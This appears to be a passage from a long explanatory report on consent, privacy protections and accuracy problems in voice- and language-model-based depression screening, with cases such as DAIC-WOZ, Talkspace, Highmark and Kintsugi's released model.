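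The vendor could fairly object to asking patients about every update, since software changes often and patients would stop paying attention. A sensible rule would be to ask again when the software starts drawing a new kind of conclusion about the patient, such as a depression score, but not when it only gets better at recognizing accents.

This rule is harder to apply if the scribe starts adding "low mood" to its notes. If the patient said she had been feeling low, the software is only writing down what she told the therapist, but if it inferred her mood from long pauses, it is screening her, even though it reports no score.

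The clinic should not run the depression score on a patient's recordings, new or old, until that patient agrees. Otherwise, a vendor that had kept a year of audio could score every session since the patient signed up. With a 14-day retention limit like Kaiser's, it could score only the last two weeks.

The request for consent can be short. The therapist can explain that software estimates from the patient's voice whether they might be depressed, that the estimate is sometimes wrong, who will see the result, and that the patient can refuse the screening without losing the scribe or the therapist. Anyone who refuses can still fill in a PHQ-9.

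## Consent to reuse recordings for research and model training

A patient who accepts a depression score as part of her care may still object if a company keeps the recording to improve its software. Keeping it for that reason would be secondary use, which means using a recording for something other than its original purpose. Research on sessions that a therapist recorded for supervision is also secondary use.

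### Ways of asking

Specific consent covers one named project. Broad consent covers a range of future projects within stated limits, such as mental health research at non-profit institutions. With dynamic consent, people hear about each new project, usually through an app or website, and can change their answers. An opt-out system includes everyone who does not object. An ethics board can also waive consent. US federal rules allow this only if, among other conditions, the research poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably go ahead without the waiver and would not harm participants' rights or welfare.

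The main practical difference between the consent systems is how they treat people who don't reply. Suppose a researcher in 2026 wants to run a new language model on interviews from 2014. Nobody could have named that project in 2014, so specific consent would require contacting every participant again. Broad consent would probably cover it. Dynamic consent would exclude anyone who missed the request because their email address had changed, while an opt-out system would include them.

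Real consent forms often mix these approaches. The Luxembourg Institute of Health's *Data Protection Notice* lets participants in a voice study decide separately whether other researchers, public or private, may use their data for later work on vocal biomarkers. Mayo Clinic warns near the start of one form that building diagnostic tools may require sharing people's voices with for-profit companies. At Oakland CBT, a therapy practice, therapists may not use even de-identified information about clients in research, training or writing unless the client gives permission by initialing the form.

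Sentio's *Participant Informed Consent (Phase 2)* is more permissive. It allows researchers to reuse or share information "without your additional consent" once they have removed identifiers. Many research forms contain similar wording. Participants' control over their information then depends on de-identification, which often works badly for life stories and voices.

In ordinary therapy, the therapist rather than the patient may be the one who accepts a note-taking company's terms. *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* (2025), an article in the left-wing magazine Jacobin, reports that some companies' terms allow them to sell therapy records and use them to train other AI products. Therapists accept those terms, possibly without noticing. Therapists objected when SimplePractice, which sells practice-management software, told them in 2026 that it would keep AI-generated session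 transcripts by default after de-identifying them under Safe Harbor (ClearHealthCosts, 2026). By contrast, the co-chief executive of Berries, a note-taking tool for therapists, told NPR that the company deletes audio immediately and does not train its models on sessions (Michigan Public, 2026).

### DAIC, Talkspace and Highmark

Participants in the DAIC interviews chose separately whether to share their data for research, so they could talk to Ellie without releasing the recording to other laboratories. But the consent was broad, and someone who gave it more than a decade ago could hardly have foreseen language models that infer depression from a transcript, or software that matches voices across the web.

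Talkspace, an American company that offers therapy by text message, obtained clients' consent to research through its user agreement. Malgaroli, Tseng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Health Care Work With Anxiety and Depression*, analysed messages from 820 health workers and 820 other clients who sought therapy in spring 2020. Before using the platform, all had agreed that their data could be used "in a deidentified, aggregated format for research purposes". Cornell University's ethics board approved the study.

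The health workers' consent was much weaker than that of DAIC's participants. They signed up for a free month of therapy during the first wave of the pandemic, and 73.3% had moderate to severe symptoms of anxiety or depression. Few people in that position read a user agreement closely, and anyone who objected to the research would presumably have had to find a therapist elsewhere.

To protect privacy, the researchers analysed word patterns instead of reading whole conversations, and they did not receive the workers' professional licence records. Their software still picked out 414 nurses and 148 physicians from what people had written about their jobs.

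Talkspace has since used clients' conversations to build products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce reports that the company created its own language model from anonymised interactions that users "had consented to share". According to Proof News' *Woman’s Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court*, Talkspace's database of 140 million messages has helped train a "therapy companion" chatbot. Clients may have accepted different wording in later years, but consent to research on aggregated data doesn't obviously cover a commercial chatbot. Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Talkspace employees claim mobile therapy company mines transcripts for marketing purposes* reports that former employees had earlier claimed the company searched transcripts for phrases to use in marketing, which Talkspace denied.

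Highmark's members had agreed only to have their calls recorded "for quality and training purposes", according to *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*. The ethics board of Allegheny Health Network, a hospital group that Highmark Health owns, classified the study as quality improvement, which exempted it from continuing review. Highmark's data governance committee also approved it.

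Highmark then sent the calls to Ellipsis with each member's age, sex and zip code. Ellipsis removed names and health details only after the audio arrived, so it initially held unredacted calls. Highmark had meant to leave out children and calls with extra speakers, but it sent some anyway. Ellipsis excluded 76 recordings after delivery, which left the 2,007 usable calls. The paper estimates that about 3% of those, or roughly 60, should also have been excluded.

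Quality improvement usually means measuring and improving an organisation's own services, while research aims at knowledge that others can use. This project did some of both. Highmark could use the results to decide whether the software would help its care managers. But the paper also tested a general hypothesis about speech and depression, and Ellipsis tuned its proprietary model on 1,336 of the calls.

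Health organisations have used recorded calls this way before. Kintsugi describes analysing more than 16,000 recordings from a large provider network's clinical call centres, along with patients' race, veteran status, diagnoses and past PHQ-9 scores. Before adopting the software, the network wanted to know how many patients would be flagged.

### What "training" meant to the callers

When a company says it may record a call for quality and training, most people probably imagine a supervisor listening to it or a new employee learning from it. The Highmark calls took place between January 2019 and January 2023, when few callers would have thought of machine learning.

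The phrase can arguably be read more broadly. Developers do train models, and a tool that helps care managers notice depression could improve the quality of care managers' work. The phrase also gives some support for using 671 calls in the final test, which measured whether the software worked.

The announcement gives much less support for tuning the model. Consent depends on what the listener could reasonably have understood, and if "training" covers both teaching employees and adjusting an outside company's software, it sets almost no limit. On that reading, Highmark could also have let a company use members' voices to train a speech synthesiser. Mentioning "developing software that detects health conditions from your voice" would have made the announcement only a few seconds longer.

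### The case for not asking again

Supporters of reuse argue that it adds little risk because the recording already exists and researchers want patterns across thousands of people, not private details about any one person. *Validating the efficacy and value proposition of mental fitness vocal biomarkers*, a study of a commercial voice tool, suggests that software that uses only the sound of speech raises "comparatively minimal privacy concerns".

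*Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) studied 390 pregnant women who consented to record their voices and answer depression questionnaires. The researchers linked most of the women to data about their zip codes. The ethics board at the University of California, San Diego classed the study as "not human participants research" because it collected no identifiable information. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the voice-matching research described earlier. Making extra copies of recordings also increases the risk that someone will leak or steal them.

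A better argument for reuse without asking is that asking for consent can distort the sample. Suppose 300 of 1,000 callers are depressed, and 60% of them agree to share their recordings, compared with 80% of the others. The sample then has 180 depressed people out of 740, or 24% instead of 30%. A researcher who knows who refused can correct the proportion, but she still can't learn how those people speak, and the most withdrawn patients may be the most likely to refuse.

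Volunteer samples look unusual. In *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier Kintsugi model on people who had answered social media advertisements, given informed consent and received five dollars. Just over 45% scored above 10 on the PHQ-9. About 69% were women and the average age was 37, even though the company had aimed extra advertisements at men and older people. The model also missed depression more often in men than in women. The researchers think this may be partly because its training data included fewer men.

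Reusing existing calls avoids the bias that comes from refusals, but it still misses everyone who never speaks to a care manager. Members in the Highmark sample were older, with an average age of about 53, so a company that tested only on volunteers would have learned less about people like them. But about 68% were women, almost the same share as among Kintsugi's volunteers, and the average PHQ-8 score was above 10.

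Whether a waiver is reasonable also depends on whether researchers could have asked for consent. The primary-care visits that Chen and colleagues analysed took place two decades ago, and many of those patients will have moved or died, so a waiver makes sense if the recordings stay in a secure setting. Highmark had current records for its members and could have written to them, or at least offered an opt-out. Many refusals would have been awkward for the study, but they would also have shown that the original announcement did not reflect what members wanted.

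### What the DAIC licence leaves out

After participants agree to share their recordings, the access agreement determines what others may do with them. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Extended DAIC End-User License Agreement* allows only non-commercial research and forbids users to pass any part of the database to a third party. Publications may use the data for illustration if they protect participants' identities. The remaining terms cover citation, changes to the licence and the absence of a warranty.

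The licence has no rules on encryption, who else in a laboratory may open the files, or reporting a theft, and it sets no date for deleting the files. It does not forbid users from identifying or contacting participants, although HIPAA requires such a ban when a clinic shares certain partly identifiable records for research. It doesn't mention models that users train on the data.

Suppose the ex-husband from the earlier examples is a graduate student who downloads the interviews and compares them with an old voicemail. He doesn't sell, share or publish anything, so his only breach of the licence is using the recordings to spy on his former wife rather than for research. A computer scientist who tried to identify every participant for a paper on privacy could reasonably argue that the licence allowed it, as long as the paper named nobody.

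A researcher who pastes a transcript into a commercial chatbot has arguably given part of the database to a third party, but may not think of it that way. It is also unclear whether publishing a model trained on the interviews counts as distributing part of them.

The institute can change the terms at any time, and users must sign the new version to keep their access, so it could add a ban on re-identification. But someone who already has the files could refuse to sign, and nothing in the current terms would require that person to delete them. Stricter terms would not stop someone determined to identify participants, but honest researchers would know the limits, and a university would have clear grounds to discipline someone who crossed them.

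### What withdrawal can mean after training

A participant who withdraws early can usually get their recording deleted. Once other laboratories have copies, the original team can only ask them to delete theirs. If a developer has already trained a model on the recording, deleting the file does not change the model.

How much a trained model can reveal about a person whose data it was trained on depends on what it outputs. A language model trained on therapy messages could repeat some of them word for word. A depression screen that returns one number cannot reproduce a session, but it may still reveal whether a particular person's recording was in its training data.

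Membership inference means working out whether a particular recording was used to train a model. Models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. An attacker can train several imitation models, some with the recording and some without it, and compare their outputs. The attacker then runs the recording through the real model and checks which group its output resembles. With a depression screen, a suspiciously accurate estimate of someone's PHQ-9 score would be a clue that their recording was in the training data.

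An attack on a trained model can sometimes show that a particular person's recording was in the training data. For a volunteer recruited through an advertisement, this would reveal only that they had joined a study, but if all the data came from one psychiatric clinic, it would reveal that the person had been a patient there.

Federated learning trains a shared model while each hospital keeps its own recordings. A central server sends the model to each hospital, which trains it on local recordings and returns only the changes to the model. The server averages these changes and repeats the process. Suhas BN and Saeed Abdullah simulated this with the DAIC-WOZ dataset in 2022 and reported accuracy 4 to 6% lower than with ordinary training.

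That is a small drawback compared with having to send audio to a company like Ellipsis. But the model updates the hospital sends back can leak information about the recordings, and so can the finished model. Federated learning also doesn't remove the need for consent, because the hospital is still using its patients' sessions to train a model.

Differential privacy, which the random word replacement described earlier applied to single words, can also protect the people in a model's training data. During training, the software caps the influence of each example and adds random noise. The strength of the protection is a number called epsilon (ε). For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results, the training method M must satisfy:

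P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Including a person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. Many practical versions also allow a very small probability that the limit fails.

Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can raise an attacker's confidence that someone's data was used to train it. By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the model equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times more likely that model is with the person's data than without it. This multiplier is at most e^ε. If the odds start even, the attacker's confidence can reach at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). For an ε of 1, that is 2.718 / 3.718, or 73%.

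| Epsilon | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 35.5% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 96.8% |

These are worst cases, and real attacks are usually much less successful. Still, an epsilon of 8 guarantees very little privacy, so a developer who promises differential privacy without stating the epsilon tells patients little about how well they are protected.

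A guarantee that covers each recording, rather than each person, also gives less protection to people who contributed more than one. If someone contributed two recordings, each with an epsilon of 1, the person's epsilon can be as high as 2, which raises the limit from 73% to 88%. If a developer cuts hour-long sessions into hundreds of short clips, a guarantee per clip could be almost worthless.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more in small datasets for the same level of protection. A standard method for publishing the average of a value between 0 and 1 with an epsilon of 1 adds noise of about 1/n, where n is the number of people. The noise is about 0.005 for DAIC-WOZ, which has 189 participants, and 0.00004 for Kintsugi's training set, which has 23,743. Training a model involves a huge number of such noisy steps, so a strong guarantee could easily ruin a model trained on DAIC-WOZ.

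Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove a person's influence from a model after training. The surest way is to retrain the model without that person's recordings. To reduce the computation this takes, a developer can divide the recordings into, say, 20 groups, train a separate model on each and combine their scores. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used that person's recordings. Faster methods adjust the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on them, but it is hard to prove that these methods have succeeded.

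Differential privacy with a low epsilon makes withdrawal matter less, because the model would have turned out much the same without the person's recordings. This doesn't satisfy someone who objects to helping build a depression screen. An honest consent form would give a date after which the developer can delete a recording but will not retrain the model.

### Kintsugi's released model

Once Kintsugi published its model in 2026, withdrawing consent could no longer recall it. Hart reported in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* for The Verge that the company closed after failing to get FDA clearance. Its founder, Grace Chang, could have sold the technology or left it unused. She wrote in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that the company had spent $30 million on its work and refused to let it "disappear into a closed acquisition".

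*Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the accompanying model card by Abramenko, Stein and Vaz, describes about 863 hours of speech from about 35,000 people. It states that the company cannot share the audio "for privacy reasons". It does not report what the speakers consented to, whether they could withdraw, or whether the developers used differential privacy or any similar protection.

The 35,000 people may have consented even though a consent statement is missing. Mazur and colleagues obtained informed consent and ethics board approval for their study of the earlier model, and the later recordings may have come from similar volunteers. But the 14,898 people in that study answered the question "How was your day?", while the card for the released data describes prompts about things like hobbies and sport. The earlier paper therefore doesn't show what the 35,000 agreed to.

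Kintsugi also collected recordings through a voice-journaling app that it says had more than 200,000 downloads, which gave it a dataset far larger than DAIC-WOZ. Tundra Space's *Activating Voice Journaling for Mental Health With Voice Biomarkers*, a copy of a trial record, lists a retrospective study, with an enrolment of 50,000, of recordings that users made between 2019 and 2021. People who had used the app to unburden themselves became research subjects, which they may have agreed to in the app's terms.

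Kintsugi's page in Apple's App Store has carried the label "Data Not Collected", though the label could describe a later version of the app. It is also unclear whether any of the journal entries were used to train the released model.

Kintsugi also published some information about individual speakers. *dam-dataset* has 15,147 rows, one for each recording that the company used to check and test the model. It has columns for a user code, age, gender, ethnicity, state, income and the answer to each PHQ-9 question, including the one about suicidal thoughts. According to its description, the dataset contains no personally identifiable information.

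Combinations of details could single people out even without names and addresses. The checking and test sets cover roughly 11,400 people, of whom 0.8%, or about 90, are Native American. That is an average of about two per state, so adding age and gender would often narrow the group to one person. A stranger would not know who that person was, but a sister who knew they had taken part might, if the relevant columns were filled in.

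Anyone who has an original audio file could also run the released model on it and look for the same score in the table, which would lead them to the speaker's questionnaire answers. Few people outside Kintsugi should have those files, but a closed company may not be able to say who holds them now. Cincinnati's Clarigent Health, whose app transcribed and analysed counselling sessions in more than 80 schools, left its office and shut down its website in early 2025, according to the Cincinnati Enquirer's *AI startup featured in Enquirer investigation vacates office, shuts down website*. A student who wanted a recording deleted would have had trouble finding someone to ask.

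Kintsugi released the table and the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows the commercial use and redistribution that the Extended DAIC licence forbids. Copies of the model are already circulating. One developer has published *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, a smaller version that can run on a phone. Even if Kintsugi retrained its model without a participant's speech, these copies would not change.

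The release has also helped outside researchers. Wiley and colleagues could test the model without the company's permission, and found that it performed no better than chance against one depression questionnaire in pregnant women but somewhat better against another. Nobody outside Ellipsis can do the same with its proprietary model. The table of scores lets other researchers check how different thresholds would affect different groups.

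The model itself probably adds little privacy risk for most of the 35,000 speakers, because it returns two scores and each person supplied only a minute or two of talk about an ordinary subject. People whom someone later scores with the model have more to lose, and they never dealt with Kintsugi. But a participant could reasonably have agreed to help a company build a tool for clinics and refused to help build one that anybody can use on anyone.

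It is not difficult to ask people in advance whether models trained on their recordings can be made public. The *Privacy Policy* for a voice donation project run by Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, separates two permissions. Donors can allow Kyutai to train speech models and release them publicly, to publish the recordings, or both. They must accept at least one to take part, and those who accept the first know that the models may be made public.

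### Synthetic interviews

Invented interviews can replace patients' recordings for some purposes, such as checking that the software separates two speakers properly or teaching students how to use it. A language model can write a conversation between Ellie and a depressed veteran, and a speech program can read it aloud. If the model is given only a general description, no participant's session is at risk.

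Synthetic recordings, scripted by a language model and voiced by a speech program, are a poor basis for a depression screening model. The scripts would reflect the language model's stereotype of depressed speech, and a screening model trained on them would learn that stereotype. If every depressed character uses sad words, for example, the screening model might miss a patient who jokes throughout the session. The speech program would also determine the pauses, so they wouldn't reflect how depression affects speech. The developer would have to make up the depression labels too, because an invented speaker can't fill in a PHQ-9 questionnaire.

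Developers can get closer to real speech by generating new interviews from real ones, but this brings back the privacy risk. Wen and Li's synthetic interviews could often be traced to the real Reddit users they were based on, although the researchers had deliberately kept each person's details together to test identification. Mixing details from many patients would reduce this risk, and developers could also train the generator with differential privacy.

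Making the synthetic interviews would still be a secondary use of the originals. If Highmark had asked a company to generate 2,000 artificial calls from its members' real ones, it would have faced the same question about what those members had agreed to. The company would also have needed some of the real calls to test a screen trained on the artificial ones.

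## How often the screens are wrong, and why

The case for recording patients and reusing what they said depends on how well the resulting screens work. A screen is wrong when it flags someone who does not have depression (a false positive) or clears someone who does (a false negative).

### What a flag means among 1,000 people

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are depressed, using software with 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity. The software finds 75 of the depressed people and misses 25. It also wrongly flags a quarter of the other 900, or 225 people. Of the 300 people flagged, 75 are depressed, so a flag is right 25% of the time. The earlier calculation for the PHQ-9, with 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, gave 39%.

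The 75% figures come from Kintsugi's slides for the FDA, where they were a lower bound in a hypothetical case, not a trial result. They are still a fair guide because the results of the best published tests on large groups are close to them.

The table shows how often a flag is right as depression becomes more common.

| Depressed people per 1,000 | Flags that are right, at 75% and 75% | Flags that are right, at 85% and 85% |
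|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 23% |
| 100 | 25% | 39% |
| 200 | 43% | 59% |
| 300 | 56% | 71% |
| 450 | 71% | 82% |

A company can report a high positive predictive value by testing its software on a group in which depression is common. Kintsugi's own validation study, *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, found a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%. Flags were right 69% of the time, but about 45% of the volunteers had high PHQ-9 scores. The paper puts the share of Americans with major depressive episodes at 8.6%. At that rate, the same software's flags would be right about 20% of the time.

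A low figure doesn't make a screen useless if a flag only leads to another check. Suppose the clinic gives the PHQ-9 to the 300 people the software flagged, and the two tools make unrelated mistakes. The questionnaire would flag about 64 of the 75 depressed people and 34 of the 225 others, so 65% of the people flagged twice would be depressed. The clinic would give 700 fewer questionnaires than if it gave everyone the PHQ-9, but it would find 64 depressed people instead of 85.

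Some software can also return an indeterminate result. In Kintsugi's study, 920 of the 4,456 people in the validation group got this result, and the sensitivity and specificity exclude them. The company's later slides give an indeterminate rate of 35%. If 35% of both the depressed and the other people in the clinic got indeterminate results, the software would find 49 depressed people, miss 16 and wrongly flag 146. A flag would still be right 25% of the time, but 35 depressed people would have no result, and the clinic would need another way to screen them.

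Depressed people may also be more likely to get an indeterminate result. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, tested many versions of a language-model screen on DAIC-WOZ. Counting a result only when at least 80% of the versions agreed raised the accuracy of the majority verdict from 78% to 86%, mostly by excluding people who were hard to classify. This left 47% of the participants with high PHQ-8 scores without a result, compared with 21% of the others.

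Kintsugi also dropped 6,574 of 21,472 otherwise eligible volunteers (31%) because their audio files were invalid. A clinic with better microphones might exclude fewer people.

### Four sources of error

Suppose software wrongly flags a man called Tom. One possible reason is random error, meaning chance variation between recordings. He might have had a cold, or the phone line might have been bad.

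The software may also have learned from flawed labels. If many people in its training data scored high on the questionnaire because of pain and poor sleep, it would learn to flag people who sound like them, including Tom with his bad back.

The screen may have learned the wrong cue, one that accompanies depression in the training recordings but isn't a sign of it. For example, the interviewer might have asked depressed participants about therapy more often, and Tom's doctor happened to ask him about it too.

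Finally, Tom may be unlike the people in the training data. Software trained on 30-year-olds describing their holidays could easily misjudge an 80-year-old recovering from a stroke.

Recording Tom again would help only with random error. The other mistakes would probably recur, so a score can be consistent and still wrong. For example, in *Word-aligned prosody reflects speaker differences more than depression or PTSD severity*, Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) measured the pitch, pitch range, loudness and length of the words that DAIC-WOZ participants spoke, then compared two halves of each interview. The halves agreed closely, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.996, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet no measurement had a correlation stronger than 0.044 with the PHQ-8 score. The study covered only four simple measurements, so a neural network might still find something useful in the sound.

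### When the setup decides the result

Anyone who uses a language model as a screen has to choose the model, word the instructions and decide how to turn its answers into a score. Lin made 880 versions of a screen by varying these choices, using 11 openly available models, and ran them all on the 189 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Their AUCs ranged from 0.34 to 0.88, with a median of 0.75, and no participant got the same verdict from all 880 versions.

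Even similarly accurate versions produced different results. On average, two versions chosen at random from the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70 gave opposite results for 40% of participants. Lin repeated the analysis on 86 new interviews and again found 40% disagreement.

Most of this disagreement arose because some versions gave everyone higher scores than others. A clinic that compared only AUCs would not see this difference. Typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. In a group of 100 people, 30 of whom scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, the Qwen version would flag 24 people and miss 14 of the 30, while the Mistral version would flag 80 and miss one.

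Trivial changes to the screens had large effects on their results. Some versions answered each PHQ-8 question with a letter from A to D. Reversing the letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points.

A clinic can correct part of the problem by giving some of its own patients a questionnaire and resetting the threshold to match their answers. With questionnaires from 40 participants, Lin raised average accuracy from 61% to 75% and halved the disagreement to 20%. The remaining disagreement was about whom to flag, not how many, so a new threshold could not remove it. The 75% accuracy is also only slightly better than clearing everyone, which would have been right for about 70% of these participants.

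The corpus's licence required Lin to process the interviews locally, which limited the study to models small enough for a workstation. Lin also didn't let the models reason before answering. Larger models ranked participants better, but the share they flagged still varied by tens of percentage points depending on the setup. The strongest commercial models might vary less.

Some evidence on stronger models comes from acted interviews. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared ten models, which read transcripts, with 108 early-career clinicians, who watched the recordings. Each rated 100 possible symptoms and signs, and an expert panel supplied the reference answers. On the depression case, GPT-5.1 matched the panel on 81% of items, and the clinicians averaged 79%. This result comes from a single depressed character, so it can't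 be used to estimate how many healthy people the model would flag.

Tests that follow real patients forward in time are rare. *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* reviewed 29 studies of screening and diagnosis and found that 14 used existing records, 13 used vignettes or simulations, and two were prospective.

### How a flawed label adds errors

The questionnaire's mistakes add to the software's. Suppose the software has 75% sensitivity and specificity measured against the PHQ-9, and the PHQ-9 has 85% for both measured against a diagnostic interview. Of 100 people with depression, the questionnaire would identify 85, and the software would flag about 64 of them. It would also flag about four of the 15 whom the questionnaire missed. The software's sensitivity to actual depression would therefore fall from 75% to about 68%, as would its specificity. If 100 of 1,000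 people screened had depression, about 19% of the people flagged would be depressed.

This calculation assumes that the software's mistakes are unrelated to the questionnaire's. The software would do better than this if it detected depression in people who understate their symptoms on the questionnaire, as its developers hope it will.

*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, the study of Highmark's calls, offers some support for that hope. The researchers selected 42 calls in which the software and the PHQ-8 differed by at least two categories of severity. Five therapists listened to the calls without seeing the questionnaire or either score. Their ratings agreed with the software twice as often as with the questionnaire.

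But the therapists heard much the same material as the software, so both could have made the same mistake about someone who seemed cheerful but was privately desperate. The researchers also counted ratings one category apart as agreement. And the 42 calls were a small share of the total, so the software's overall accuracy would hardly change even if it was right about all of them.

Clinical interviews are also an imperfect standard. Kintsugi tested its software against the SCID-5, a structured interview based on the DSM-5, and its slides appear to list a kappa of 0.28 for that interview's reliability. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 10 of the same 100 people, a kappa of 0.28 would mean that only three or four people were diagnosed by both, so no software could match both clinicians well.

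Some developers check their systems against clinicians' ratings instead of patients' questionnaires. *The MADRS Pipeline* (2026) describes checking a language-model system for interviews in depression trials against about 16,000 expert ratings. People in such trials presumably already have a diagnosis, so this tests how well the system judges severity, not how well it would screen the public.

### Interviewer cues

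Ellie's operators chose her lines from a set of 191, often based on what the participant had just said. For example, they might ask "Do you still go to therapy now?" only if the participant had mentioned seeing a therapist. A model can learn to associate such questions with high PHQ-8 scores without learning anything about how depressed people talk.

Burdisso and colleagues (2024) suspected that this shortcut had inflated the results of models given both sides of the conversation. In their paper, also called *DAIC-WOZ*, they found that models trained only on Ellie's lines did at least as well as those trained only on the participants' answers.

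Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the test on DAIC-WOZ, its extended version and the Androids Corpus. They used Longformer, a neural network for long texts, and a graph-based model that relies on keywords. On the Androids interviews, Longformer had an F1 score of 0.98 when given only the interviewers' words and 0.79 when given only the participants', even though the interviewers were supposed to say very little. The keyword model relied on the interviewers' questions about family, work and the past week.

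The results for DAIC-WOZ depend on which interviews the researchers used. On the development set, which is used to compare versions of a model, the keyword model scored 0.88 with Ellie's lines and 0.85 with the participants' answers. On the separate test set, those scores fell to 0.62 and 0.59. Longformer scored higher on the test set with the participants' answers (0.68) than with Ellie's lines (0.53), so the shortcut of using Ellie's lines does not always produce a better score.

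The drop from 0.85 to 0.59 had a different cause, since Ellie's lines were not included. The researchers had tried several setups and kept the one that did best on the development set. Some of its success there was luck and did not carry over to new people.

In a real clinic, a doctor's questions can be a legitimate clue to depression, because a doctor who notices that a patient seems low will ask about it. This may be why GPT-OSS could score visits from the doctor's words alone. But if the software flags a patient because the doctor asked about her mood, the doctor learns only what he already suspected. The software may also fail when a clinic changes its standard questions.

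A screen can also pick up wrong cues from the participants themselves. Among people with PHQ-8 scores below 10, Lin's versions flagged those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) more often than their PHQ-8 scores would predict. They also flagged talkative people more often. These patterns don't prove what the models were responding to, but a clinic for veterans would have good reason to check whether its screen can tell depression from PTSD.

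### Speaker overlap

Developers often cut interviews into short clips to get more training examples. If they then divide the clips at random, the same person's speech can end up in both the training data and the test data, which is called speaker overlap. Each DAIC-WOZ participant has one interview and one label, so a model that recognises a voice from training can repeat the label it learned for that voice.

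Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much this inflates the results. They cut the 189 interviews into 6,545 clips and set aside 38 speakers for testing, using half of each speaker's clips as the test set. They trained each model twice, once on 5,117 clips from the other 151 speakers and once on the same set with 714 clips replaced by the unused half of the test speakers' clips. Both training sets were the same size, so the amount of data could not explain any difference in results.

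One model classified 97.65% of the test clips correctly with overlap, but only 58.74% without it. The best model without overlap reached 70.31%. A model that labeled everyone as not depressed would score about the same if the test speakers resembled the whole group, 70% of whom were not depressed.

The model that reached 97.65% accuracy could also identify which of the 38 speakers was talking 91% of the time, compared with less than 3% by guessing. Training it to ignore identity, much as Wang and colleagues did, lowered the identification rate to 67%. Its depression screening accuracy was still 95% on familiar speakers and rose only to 62% on unfamiliar ones.

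Overlap could also cause errors in a clinic that trained its software on patients' earlier recordings. If Karen was depressed in March but had recovered by September, software that recognises her voice might flag her again. A test would reveal this fault only if it included people whose condition had changed.

### How far to trust published results on DAIC-WOZ

Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, reviewed 66 papers that estimated PHQ-8 scores from DAIC-WOZ. Only five described their methods in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. The reviewers set a stricter standard than is usual in the field, and a poorly described result may still be correct. But they also found practices that make results unreliable or too optimistic:

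- 54 papers relied on a single training run, although results vary from run to run;
- 46 did not report results on a test set that the researchers had kept separate;
- 28 included the interviewer's words;
- six had speaker overlap, and another 16 did not give enough detail to rule it out.

Danylenko and Unold then trained their own models with and without overlap. Overlap made the audio model look more accurate during validation, lowering its average error from 4.98 to 3.60 points on the PHQ-8's 24-point scale. But on people kept out of training entirely, the error rose from 5.00 to 5.37.

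They concluded that without overlap their models did worse than predicting the mean. They based this on R², the share of the variation in people's scores that a model explains. R² falls below zero when a model does worse than giving everyone the test group's average score, and the audio model's R² was about −0.06.

But nobody knows the average of a new group in advance. Always guessing the training group's average, which a developer would know, gave an error of 5.15 points. The audio model's error was 5.00, an improvement too small to help a patient. The researchers also gave every short clip the speaker's overall PHQ-8 score, even if the clip contained no sign of depression, and they acknowledge that this may have weakened their models.

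Among the five papers that met the standard, the lowest error on a test set was 3.66 points, from a model whose input included Ellie's questions. An error of four or five points can push a true score of 7 over the cutoff and cause the person to be flagged.

### Results from real calls and visits

The Highmark study avoided several of these problems. It kept 671 calls for a final test, no member appeared in both parts of the data, and Ellipsis did not receive the questionnaire scores for those calls until it had submitted its predictions. At the usual cutoff of 10, the AUC was 0.81, and sensitivity and specificity were both 72%. At other cutoffs, the AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.85. The predictions were off by 4.06 points on average, whereas guessing the average score for everyone would probably have been off by about five.

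This is the best evidence here that software can detect signs of depression in new speakers during ordinary conversation. But 56% of the members in the final test scored 10 or more. At that rate, a flag would be right about 77% of the time, compared with 22% if only 10% of the members were depressed.

Some shortcuts may also have remained in the data. The language part of the model used the care managers' words as well as the members'. Most of the 46 care managers made several calls, so some almost certainly appeared in both the tuning and test data. Mistakes in separating the speakers also made it harder to remove the PHQ-9, so a few answers may have been left in the recordings.

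More than four-fifths of the calls were with mental health specialists. The paper reports an AUC of 0.81 for the 110 test calls with other care managers, but it reports the same figure for every subgroup in the final test, including one with only 51 members, so this may be the overall result repeated. Another measure of agreement with the PHQ-8 was lower on the other care managers' calls (0.46) than on the specialists' calls (0.55).

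Primary care is a harder test because most visits aren't about depression. In the visits Chen and colleagues studied, 253 patients (22.8%) scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. GPT-OSS identified 187 of them, a sensitivity of 74%. It also wrongly flagged about 283 other patients, so 40% of its flags were correct.

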